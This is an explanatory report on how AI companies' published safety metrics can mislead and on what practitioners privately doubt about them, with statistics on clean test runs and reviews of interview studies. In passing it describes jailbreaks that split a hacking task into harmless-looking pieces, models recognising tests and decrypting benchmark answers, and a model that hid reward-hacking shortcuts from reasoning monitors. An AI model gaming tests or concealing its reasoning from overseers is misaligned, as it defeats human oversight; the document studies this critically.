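# When practitioners privately distrust the safety metrics their organizations publish

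## What counts as a safety metric, and what counts as private doubt about it

A safety metric is any figure or graded judgment that a company building large AI models publishes as evidence about how safe its systems are. The figures include the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of attacks that get past its defenses. A graded judgment might be that the risk of catastrophic harm is "low". Practitioners are the people whose work produces, checks or relies on these metrics, including researchers, evaluators and engineers. They often know things about a metric that its readers do not, and some of them disbelieve it or what their employer concludes from it.

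A practitioner has a private doubt when they believe that a metric is wrong, or that it does not support the claim the company bases on it, and have not said so where the metric's readers can see. Dissent is a doubt that the practitioner has stated to someone, inside or outside the organization. An engineer who tells only a manager has dissented but still has a private doubt. Few studies have asked laboratory staff about their own employers' figures, so there is little direct evidence of private doubt, and it is easy to mistake other kinds of unhappiness for it.

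### What companies publish, and who reads it

Companies publish safety metrics mainly in system cards, which accompany new models and report how they were tested and the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. Anthropic tested prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model scored 94.67% through the programming interface with no further instructions, and 99.53% with a near-final version of the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. Neither test included the additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that Anthropic applies in production. The *System Card* also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests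 that the model declined, which was 0% and 0.34% in the same two settings.

Other figures count successful attacks. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, which came to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate announcement, OpenAI put Astra's refusal rate at 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier model. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. That 91.5% and Anthropic's 99.53% are both, loosely, refusal rates, but OpenAI counted attacks and Anthropic mostly counted plain requests, so comparing them doesn't show which model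 is safer.

In a risk report, which has a wider scope, a company argues for a stated level of risk from its models and practices taken together. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) makes eight numbered claims, from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", and then gives an overall assessment. In the September system card, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because disclosures about model behavior in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. That finding is a safety metric even though no instrument produced it, because readers take it as the company's measure of the danger.

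Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house, and several people can work on a single figure. For its tests of long conversations, policy experts wrote a specification for a simulated user, an older Claude model played the user, and each conversation was then graded against a rubric for its risk area. The person who wrote the specification and the person who read the transcripts may each know of a weakness the other has not seen. Outside testers also contribute, including Trajectory Labs, a contractor that spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards.

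Managers use safety metrics to decide on a release, and customers and investors see them in marketing. Regulators use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, points out that the EU AI Act relies on standard tests to help classify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

Much safety testing never reaches these readers. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety tests. Those working in industry said their companies based decisions on evaluations that used internal attacks, user logs and user feedback, but no published tests. An internal result becomes a safety metric only when the company publishes it. Until then, it may well be why an employee doubts a figure the company did publish.

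### The vocabulary of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. For example, HealthBench is a public benchmark that tests how well and how safely models handle health questions. Every model responds to the same conversations, and graders score the replies against written criteria.

Red teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to find a system's weaknesses by making it misbehave. In a typical example, testers at Trajectory Labs ran ten sessions on Fable 5.1 in which they split a forbidden hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four of the sessions, they obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, weaker model. Such an exercise mainly produces a list of ways to make the system misbehave. A success rate computed from it depends heavily on how skilled the testers were and how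 long they tried.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, which was visible in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was accurate but a poor guide to whether the system could detect a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

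A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Saturation is also a problem in tests for dangerous abilities, where a high score is a sign of danger. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

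Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behavior in tests unrepresentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment on this effect. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same statement, the cheating rate of the preceding model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice presents the results as tentative. Awareness can also inflate a score more directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web research test worked out which test it was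 and decrypted the answers.

### The number, the inference and the decision

Someone who distrusts a safety metric may be objecting to the number itself, the conclusion the company draws from it, or the decision the company bases on it.

Someone who doubts the number thinks it was measured wrongly. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the tests. An employee who noticed the error before the correction would have had this kind of doubt, and rerunning the tests would have settled it.

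A safety score can be accurate and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. One of Anthropic's biology tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five scoring criteria for one of ten pathogens, well short of Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern". Anthropic intends to retire the test because it increasingly worries that the scores do not meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader may pass designs that would fail in a laboratory and reject some that would succeed. Repeating the test would not fix this, so Anthropic needs a different test or a narrower claim.

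Someone who doubts the decision accepts both the number and the claim but thinks the release is unwise anyway. According to the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell below the company's threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, but still restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities, as it had with an earlier model. An employee could agree with the finding and think those restrictions too weak or needlessly strict. More measurement would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept. Strictly speaking, then, only doubts about the number and the inference are doubts about the metric.

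People do not always use these words for their own objections, and the reasons they give are a better guide than the label. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in public, accepts Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons and tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is low. He objects to what he calls the "decision" that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Although he uses the word "decision", he is disputing the inference, because he argues that the evidence does not support the finding.

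General fear of AI is different from private doubt about a safety metric. A researcher may expect the technology to end in catastrophe and still find no fault with the refusal rate in last month's system card. Distrust of executives, as in "I don't trust the leadership," is also separate, though it can become doubt about a metric if the person identifies a fault in a figure, as in "they left out the run that went badly."

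Limits that the company publishes beside a figure are also distinct from private doubt about it. In one test, OpenAI planted tempting targets near very hard hacking problems and saw no attacks on them by Astra. It added that a zero rate "does not establish" that the model would respect every boundary in real-world settings. An employee who repeats that caveat in confidence isn't revealing a private doubt, because the company has already published it. But a published limit doesn't cover every doubt on the same subject. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 such awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a reader of that model's card, objects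 that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. An employee who had reason to think the effect was large, and kept quiet about it, would hold a private doubt despite the published caveat.

### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a model on 2,000 harmful requests, each a single message, and counts 1,980 refusals. It reports "99% refusal of harmful requests" in its system card and concludes that the model is safe for general release. Four employees comment.

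| Speaker | Remark | Who has heard it | What the doubt concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the automatic grader | "It passes any reply that opens with an apology. About 60 of those went on to give the instructions." | Nobody | The number |
| Red-teamer | "99% is right for blunt requests. We never tried a user who argues for ten turns." | Team lead | The inference |
| Policy analyst | "I accept the figure, and I accept that the model is about that safe. With this many users it still isn't safe enough to ship." | Release committee | The decision |
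| Researcher | "The whole industry is heading for disaster and our chief executive doesn't care." | Friends | No metric |

If the engineer is right, the model refused 1,920 requests, and the correct figure is 96%. The percentage changes only slightly, but it means 80 failures where the company counted 20. Reading the 60 replies would show whether the engineer is right. The fault is realistic. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted many such replies as failures, and a laxer grader would have raised the score without any change in the model.

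Whether the red-teamer's remark counts as doubt about the metric depends on what else the card contains. If the company printed "single messages only" next to the 99%, the point about untested arguments merely repeats a known limit. The red-teamer can still object that a conclusion about general release ignores that limit, which would be a doubt about the inference. The analyst disagrees with the release, not the metric, so a survey would be wrong to count the analyst among people who distrust the 99%. The researcher might also doubt the figure, but the remark alone isn't enough to tell. The sensible next step is to ask whether the card contains any number the researcher would not repeat to a friend.

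Whether a statement counts as private doubt therefore depends on four things: who doubts, which figure they doubt, why they doubt it, and whom they have told. Many real statements do not identify a particular figure. One test developer interviewed by Li and colleagues, who worked in industry at the time, had often found safety benchmarks lacking and warned that they could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. The speaker and the reason are clear enough, but the remark is about benchmarks in general, so it cannot be counted as doubt about a figure that the speaker's own employer had published. The objection from cheema is about a particular figure, the 43%, and gives a reason to doubt what readers can conclude from it. However, it is not private, because cheema is an outside reader who raised it in a public post.

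## Working out what a published score claims and where it can be wrong

An employee's doubt about a figure is hard to assess until it is clear what the company claimed. Anyone investigating a metric should start with the published document and write down the claim, the denominator, the model version, how hard testers tried to make the model misbehave, what result would have counted against safety, and the caveats. Companies often leave some of these out, and the investigator should list those gaps too, since an employee probably knows more about them than a reader does.

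### Taking a figure apart

A published score's claim is whatever the company wants readers to conclude from the number, and it is often broader than what the test measures. Readers can compare the claim with what the test's makers say it measures. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that companies describe the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, depending on how they are presenting the model.

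The meaning of a rate depends on what its denominator counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. The choice of unit can also make a figure look larger or smaller. Gray Swan's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, is the rate of success within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding.

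Companies often test a model shortly before they finish it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that all evaluations were run on a "near-final release checkpoint", a saved copy of the model from late in its development. The released model may differ only trivially from that copy, but only someone who knows what changed afterwards can tell. In its programming interface, xAI also adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy and filters what users send. Additions like these can change a score considerably. Anthropic's harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 differed by almost five percentage points between two settings, so a reader needs to know which instructions and filters were switched on during the test.

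Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by giving it tools, better instructions or several attempts. Poor elicitation makes the results of a test for dangerous abilities look reassuring. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had a single attempt. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

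A reader can next look for a threshold, meaning a result that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic had one for its gene-synthesis test of Mythos 5.1. Without a threshold, the reader has to guess how bad a score would have had to be to change the conclusion. It also matters whether the company chose the threshold before it saw the scores, which published documents rarely make clear.

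Finally, the caveats show which doubts a company has already made public. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) explains what the company's fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal, and where each falls short. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and another on the key assumptions behind its assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) comments on elicitation and has a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training. An employee can still have a private doubt about one of these subjects, such as thinking that one of Google's listed assumptions is false.

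### What a run without failures can establish

Companies sometimes report that a model never failed a test. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

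After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In a product with 10 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. The true rate could also be zero, since 0.3% is only an upper limit.

The calculation assumes that the uses resemble the tests, and they may not. If every test was a harmful request, but only one use in 1,000 is, the bound applies to 10,000 uses a day and allows up to 30 failures. If real attackers are more skilled or persistent than the testers were, the bound does not apply to them. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with each other but only 0.057 when compared with the queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent attacks, but Kaur knows of no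 large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

Test items are often not independent either, because writers produce many variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per template and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to items from the same template. With 25 items per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 1,000 tests then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but a more exact model also raises the bound.

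### The evidential ceiling

The rule of three gives the failure rates that a clean run leaves open. Kaur also works out how far a clean run should change a reader's mind. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, that the model's risk is too high and that it is acceptable, within a fixed testing budget. For a clean run of *n* prompts the factor is

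[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

where *p*ᵤ is the harm rate of an unsafe model and *p*ₛ that of an acceptable one. A factor of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all, and the closer the factor is to zero, the more strongly a clean run favors safety.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. Before seeing the results, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would produce harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a clean run, with no harmful responses, is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. Seeing a clean run would then lower the reader's probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%. A clean run is therefore strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one.

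Solving the formula for the number of prompts shows how many a company needs before a clean run can support a given claim. Kaur assumes the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

| What the clean run should achieve | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut those odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
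| Cut those odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Give an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

If a company can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, no clean result can even halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates are mostly unmeasured. But Kaur argues that for any that are, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

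Kaur audited eight evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, that chance is below 5% on seven of the eight suites. The suites are worse at comparing models. If a new model cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the improvement would range from 14.9% on the smallest suite to 59.3% on the largest, and a company would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80%.

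The audit depends on assumed harm rates, and the only information it uses about each suite is the number of items. The suites do not all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest, measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit assumes that the acceptable model has half the harm rate, but even if that model never produced harm, the factor for 520 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

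Kaur's results also count against dismissing all benchmarks. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts favors the acceptable model, because the unsafe one would be expected to fail about five times. An employee who calls every safety benchmark worthless may be right about rare harms but is wrong about common ones.

Red teaming can yield much more evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the team would also break a safe model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence either way. Readers can't tell which case applies from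 the attack success rate alone. A campaign in which each attempt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends.

### Scores that drift away from the behavior

Even a large, well-designed test can lose its value over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which were highly saturated. It also cites a survey of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Both findings concern benchmarks in general, not safety tests in particular. When the best models score within a point or two of each other, a reader without a margin of error cannot tell a real improvement from noise.

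A company can also train towards a test, sometimes without meaning to. Test items may leak into the training data, or developers may keep adjusting a model until the number they are watching improves. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident of this kind at Google. In one training run, developers mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (satisfying the grader without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

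*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so the model was probably cheating more while writing about it less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model. Still, a company that measured cheating by searching the reasoning for admissions would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

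Evaluation awareness does not always make models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behavior in similar situations in real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

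This seems to conflict with peralice's finding that Fable 5.2 cheated far less after reading that its task was part of a benchmark. But the added sentence described the benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour", so it also hinted at the purpose, which may explain the difference. When peralice gave the model an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw instead of an obvious trap, it still cheated, so a low cheating rate on traps may partly reflect how easily the model recognizes them. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated. Without a comparison with real use, a reader cannot assume that awareness has made a particular score too high or too low.

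The choice of which results to publish can mislead readers even when every score is correct. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one company, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, so readers can rarely use them to compare companies or follow one company's models over time. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve more as flexible narrative devices than as standard measurements. They studied the benchmarks that companies use to present their models, not safety tests specifically. Their data do not show that companies ran other tests and hid the results, and a company may have good reason to replace a saturated test. But such selection would have a large effect if it happened, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of doing well by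 luck on any given test has a 65% chance of doing well on at least one of ten unrelated tests.

Some properties have no score because nobody has built a test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling its own written reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from monitors. The benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

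### What critics found in the companies' reports

A critic of the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2025 similarly argued that the reports mostly failed to support the companies' claims about dangerous abilities. The models often appeared to do well on the tests, and the companies did not explain why the results indicated safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI described as nearly saturated. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its high-risk threshold, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests of weapons-related knowledge but did not compare them with human performance.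 The critic accepted that DeepMind's hacking results were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, although the company gave no threshold.

The critic also thought that companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous version. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests could not support it. Anthropic had also said that one biology benchmark was too saturated to rule out danger in Sonnet 3.7, but it did not repeat this caveat when it reported on Claude 4. The critic acknowledged picking these examples by hand, because the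 companies publish too little for a systematic check.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight companies had published about testing whether their models could help with biological weapons. They found nothing on the subject from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common benchmarks were largely saturated by June 2025. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high one is ambiguous because answering questions is so different from working in a laboratory. In one test, for example, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

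Ho and Berg could say even less about the unpublished tests. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, compared with people who had only the internet. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of such tests could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this was why Anthropic left out something as harmless as the range of possible scores. They had to take much of what the companies said on trust.

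Ho and Berg also considered the opposite complaint, that the tests exaggerate the danger. Making a biological weapon requires hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and written tests barely measure either. They thought this objection had some force and found no strong evidence that the models could enable amateurs to develop such weapons, but they saw no good reason to dismiss the possibility. They therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, though an uninformative test does not show that a model is dangerous.

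The companies have conceded part of this. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. It also said its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Since then, Google has given threat models, elicitation and conclusions their own sections in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI has published its account of what its alignment tests can and cannot reveal. Disclosures like these answer the critics only if they include the missing reasoning that connects a given score to a given level of risk.

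Ho, Berg and the critic all worked mainly from published documents, and none of them reported surveying the companies' staff. Their objections give an employee reasonable grounds for doubt, but they are not evidence that any employee has such doubts.

### What an insider can know

Some doubts about a published score can only be settled by people inside the organization. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models found only one result for which the company gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the nine included the information needed to correct for similar test items. The people who ran the tests will usually have all of this information.

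Employees may also know how well a red-team exercise would have worked on a dangerous model. Testers measure this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If their methods bring out the ability in only 20% of attempts on the control, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate. An employee who knows the rate was low has a specific, checkable reason to doubt a clean result.

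Hsu and Arnesen's comparison depended on records of how models behave in production, which outsiders normally cannot see. Outsiders also have limited access to internal tests. Transluce had to negotiate six weeks of onsite work before it could review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

The history of a score may matter most of all. Suppose a model fails six of 1,000 tests, and engineers train it on those six failures and run the same tests again. If it now passes them all, the company can truthfully report "0 failures in 1,000 tests". A reader who applies the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%, but the rule does not apply, because the engineers have already fitted the model to those tests. The reader could not tell this from the published figure. An engineer who was there would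 know, and could get a sound estimate by running 1,000 new tests that nobody had used in training.

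## What interviews and surveys of practitioners have found

When researchers asked practitioners about benchmarks in general, many had a low opinion of them. A few red-teamers, asked about their work, described bosses who wanted the attacks to fail. But none of the five interview studies on these subjects, which together cover 71 people, was designed to find out whether staff believe the safety figures their own employer publishes.

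### The people and the metrics they discussed

Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026, for about an hour each. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The questions focused on whether a benchmark stays valid as the world changes, for example when a new kind of health misinformation starts to spread.

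Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The group included a nurse and a venture capitalist. All had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. The interviewers asked what benchmarks were for and how well existing ones served that purpose. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, asked eight computer scientists, most of them PhD students, about leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI models by test scores or users' votes.

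The other two studies were about red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China about their daily work, choice of attacks and dealings with other departments. Ten worked for technology companies, including two contractors who tested other firms' systems. Five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half of the 17 had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had built or reused collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and the interviewers based their questions on datasets and papers the participants had released.

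| Study | Who took part | When | Whose metric they discussed | Did it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | 19 people in the US who used or had rejected benchmarks | Interviews in September 2024 | Mostly public benchmarks, with some internal tests | In a few interviews |
| Li and colleagues | Five developers of safety benchmarks | Interviews from November 2025 to January 2026 | Their own benchmarks and published ones in general | Yes |
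| Ren and colleagues | 17 red-teamers and people in related jobs in China | Published November 2025 | Internal tests for their own organizations or clients | Yes |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 makers and users of red-teaming datasets in eight countries | Published 2026 | Their own and other researchers' datasets and success rates | Yes |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Eight computer science researchers | Published 2026 | Leaderboards run by other organizations | No, general ability |

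Ren and colleagues came closest to asking people about their own employers, but they asked how the testing worked, not whether a published result was right.

### Doubts about public benchmarks

Li and colleagues interviewed a developer with more than ten years of experience in evaluations, who thought that companies often create and publicize safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He explained that a good score lets a company declare its product fine, while nothing in particular follows from a bad one, which is the problem of the missing threshold. A venture capitalist in the study by Hardy and colleagues said that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda". His objection was partly commercial, since he also found scores a poor guide to which young companies would succeed. Neither man was talking about a particular company's safety figure.

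Most of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed were less dismissive. They trusted benchmarks to show whether one model was better than another, or whether a change had made a model worse, but trusted them much less to show whether a model was good enough to use. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but is a poor guide to whether that person is healthier than someone else. Similarly, a policy researcher said that comparing two models' risk is feasible, but that judging one model's absolute risk is much harder because people will use the model differently from the way a benchmark does. The same difficulty applies to the absolute claims in risk reports.

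Interviewees differed on how much depends on the scores, but people can complain about benchmarks and still act on them, especially when scores are poor. A software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A research scientist said he got "very nervous" when colleagues argued from a benchmark that a model was ready to launch. A research engineer described a very poor score as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. When Hardy and colleagues labeled transcript passages by topic, they marked ten as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result and only two as describing a result that had no influence.

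The nervous research scientist built tests for safety-relevant features. He found public benchmarks unsuitable because his company defined safety through its own policies. He also avoided reporting a single number because one measure often improved while another got worse. This drove many of the developers "nuts" because they wanted one number to optimize. System cards often give readers the kind of single figure he was trying to avoid. This does not show that he doubted any figure his own employer had published, and Hardy and colleagues do not report that he did.

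Some practitioners also doubt the labels behind safety scores. A developer of a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He held group discussions and several rounds of labeling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another developer thought such disagreement was often genuine, because people in different parts of the world recognize different stereotypes, and that a benchmark should record the range of opinion. The choice can change a result considerably. If one panel finds 10 harmful replies in 1,000, and a second panel objects to the same 10 and 30 more, the harm rate is 1% by the first panel's labels and 4% by the second's.

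Four of the five developers in Li and colleagues' study had not updated their benchmarks since publishing them and had no plans to. One of the four had intended to, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using his test. The fifth, who made the remark about PR, did update his. He believed that a prompt stops being a valid test as soon as its author shares it, because companies will train models on it, so he estimated an expiration date for each dataset he released. A company that reports a score on a public safety benchmark may therefore be relying on a test its developers no longer maintain. Anyone checking such a score can ask the developers whether they still consider the benchmark valid.

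### Using a metric without trusting it

People often keep using measures they distrust. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight of their participants were skeptical of leaderboards but still treated them as rough guides. Seven knew that companies could tune models to do well on fixed tests. One of them mentioned that Meta had tested many private versions of a model on a leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and had entered a version that differed substantially from the one it released. A participant said the rankings helped "to somehow limit my search space".

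Some of this skepticism may have been a first reaction to something new, which weakens the finding. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewers showed everyone examples during the conversation. The researchers counted only three participants who described using leaderboards to narrow down their choices, and seven who relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew.

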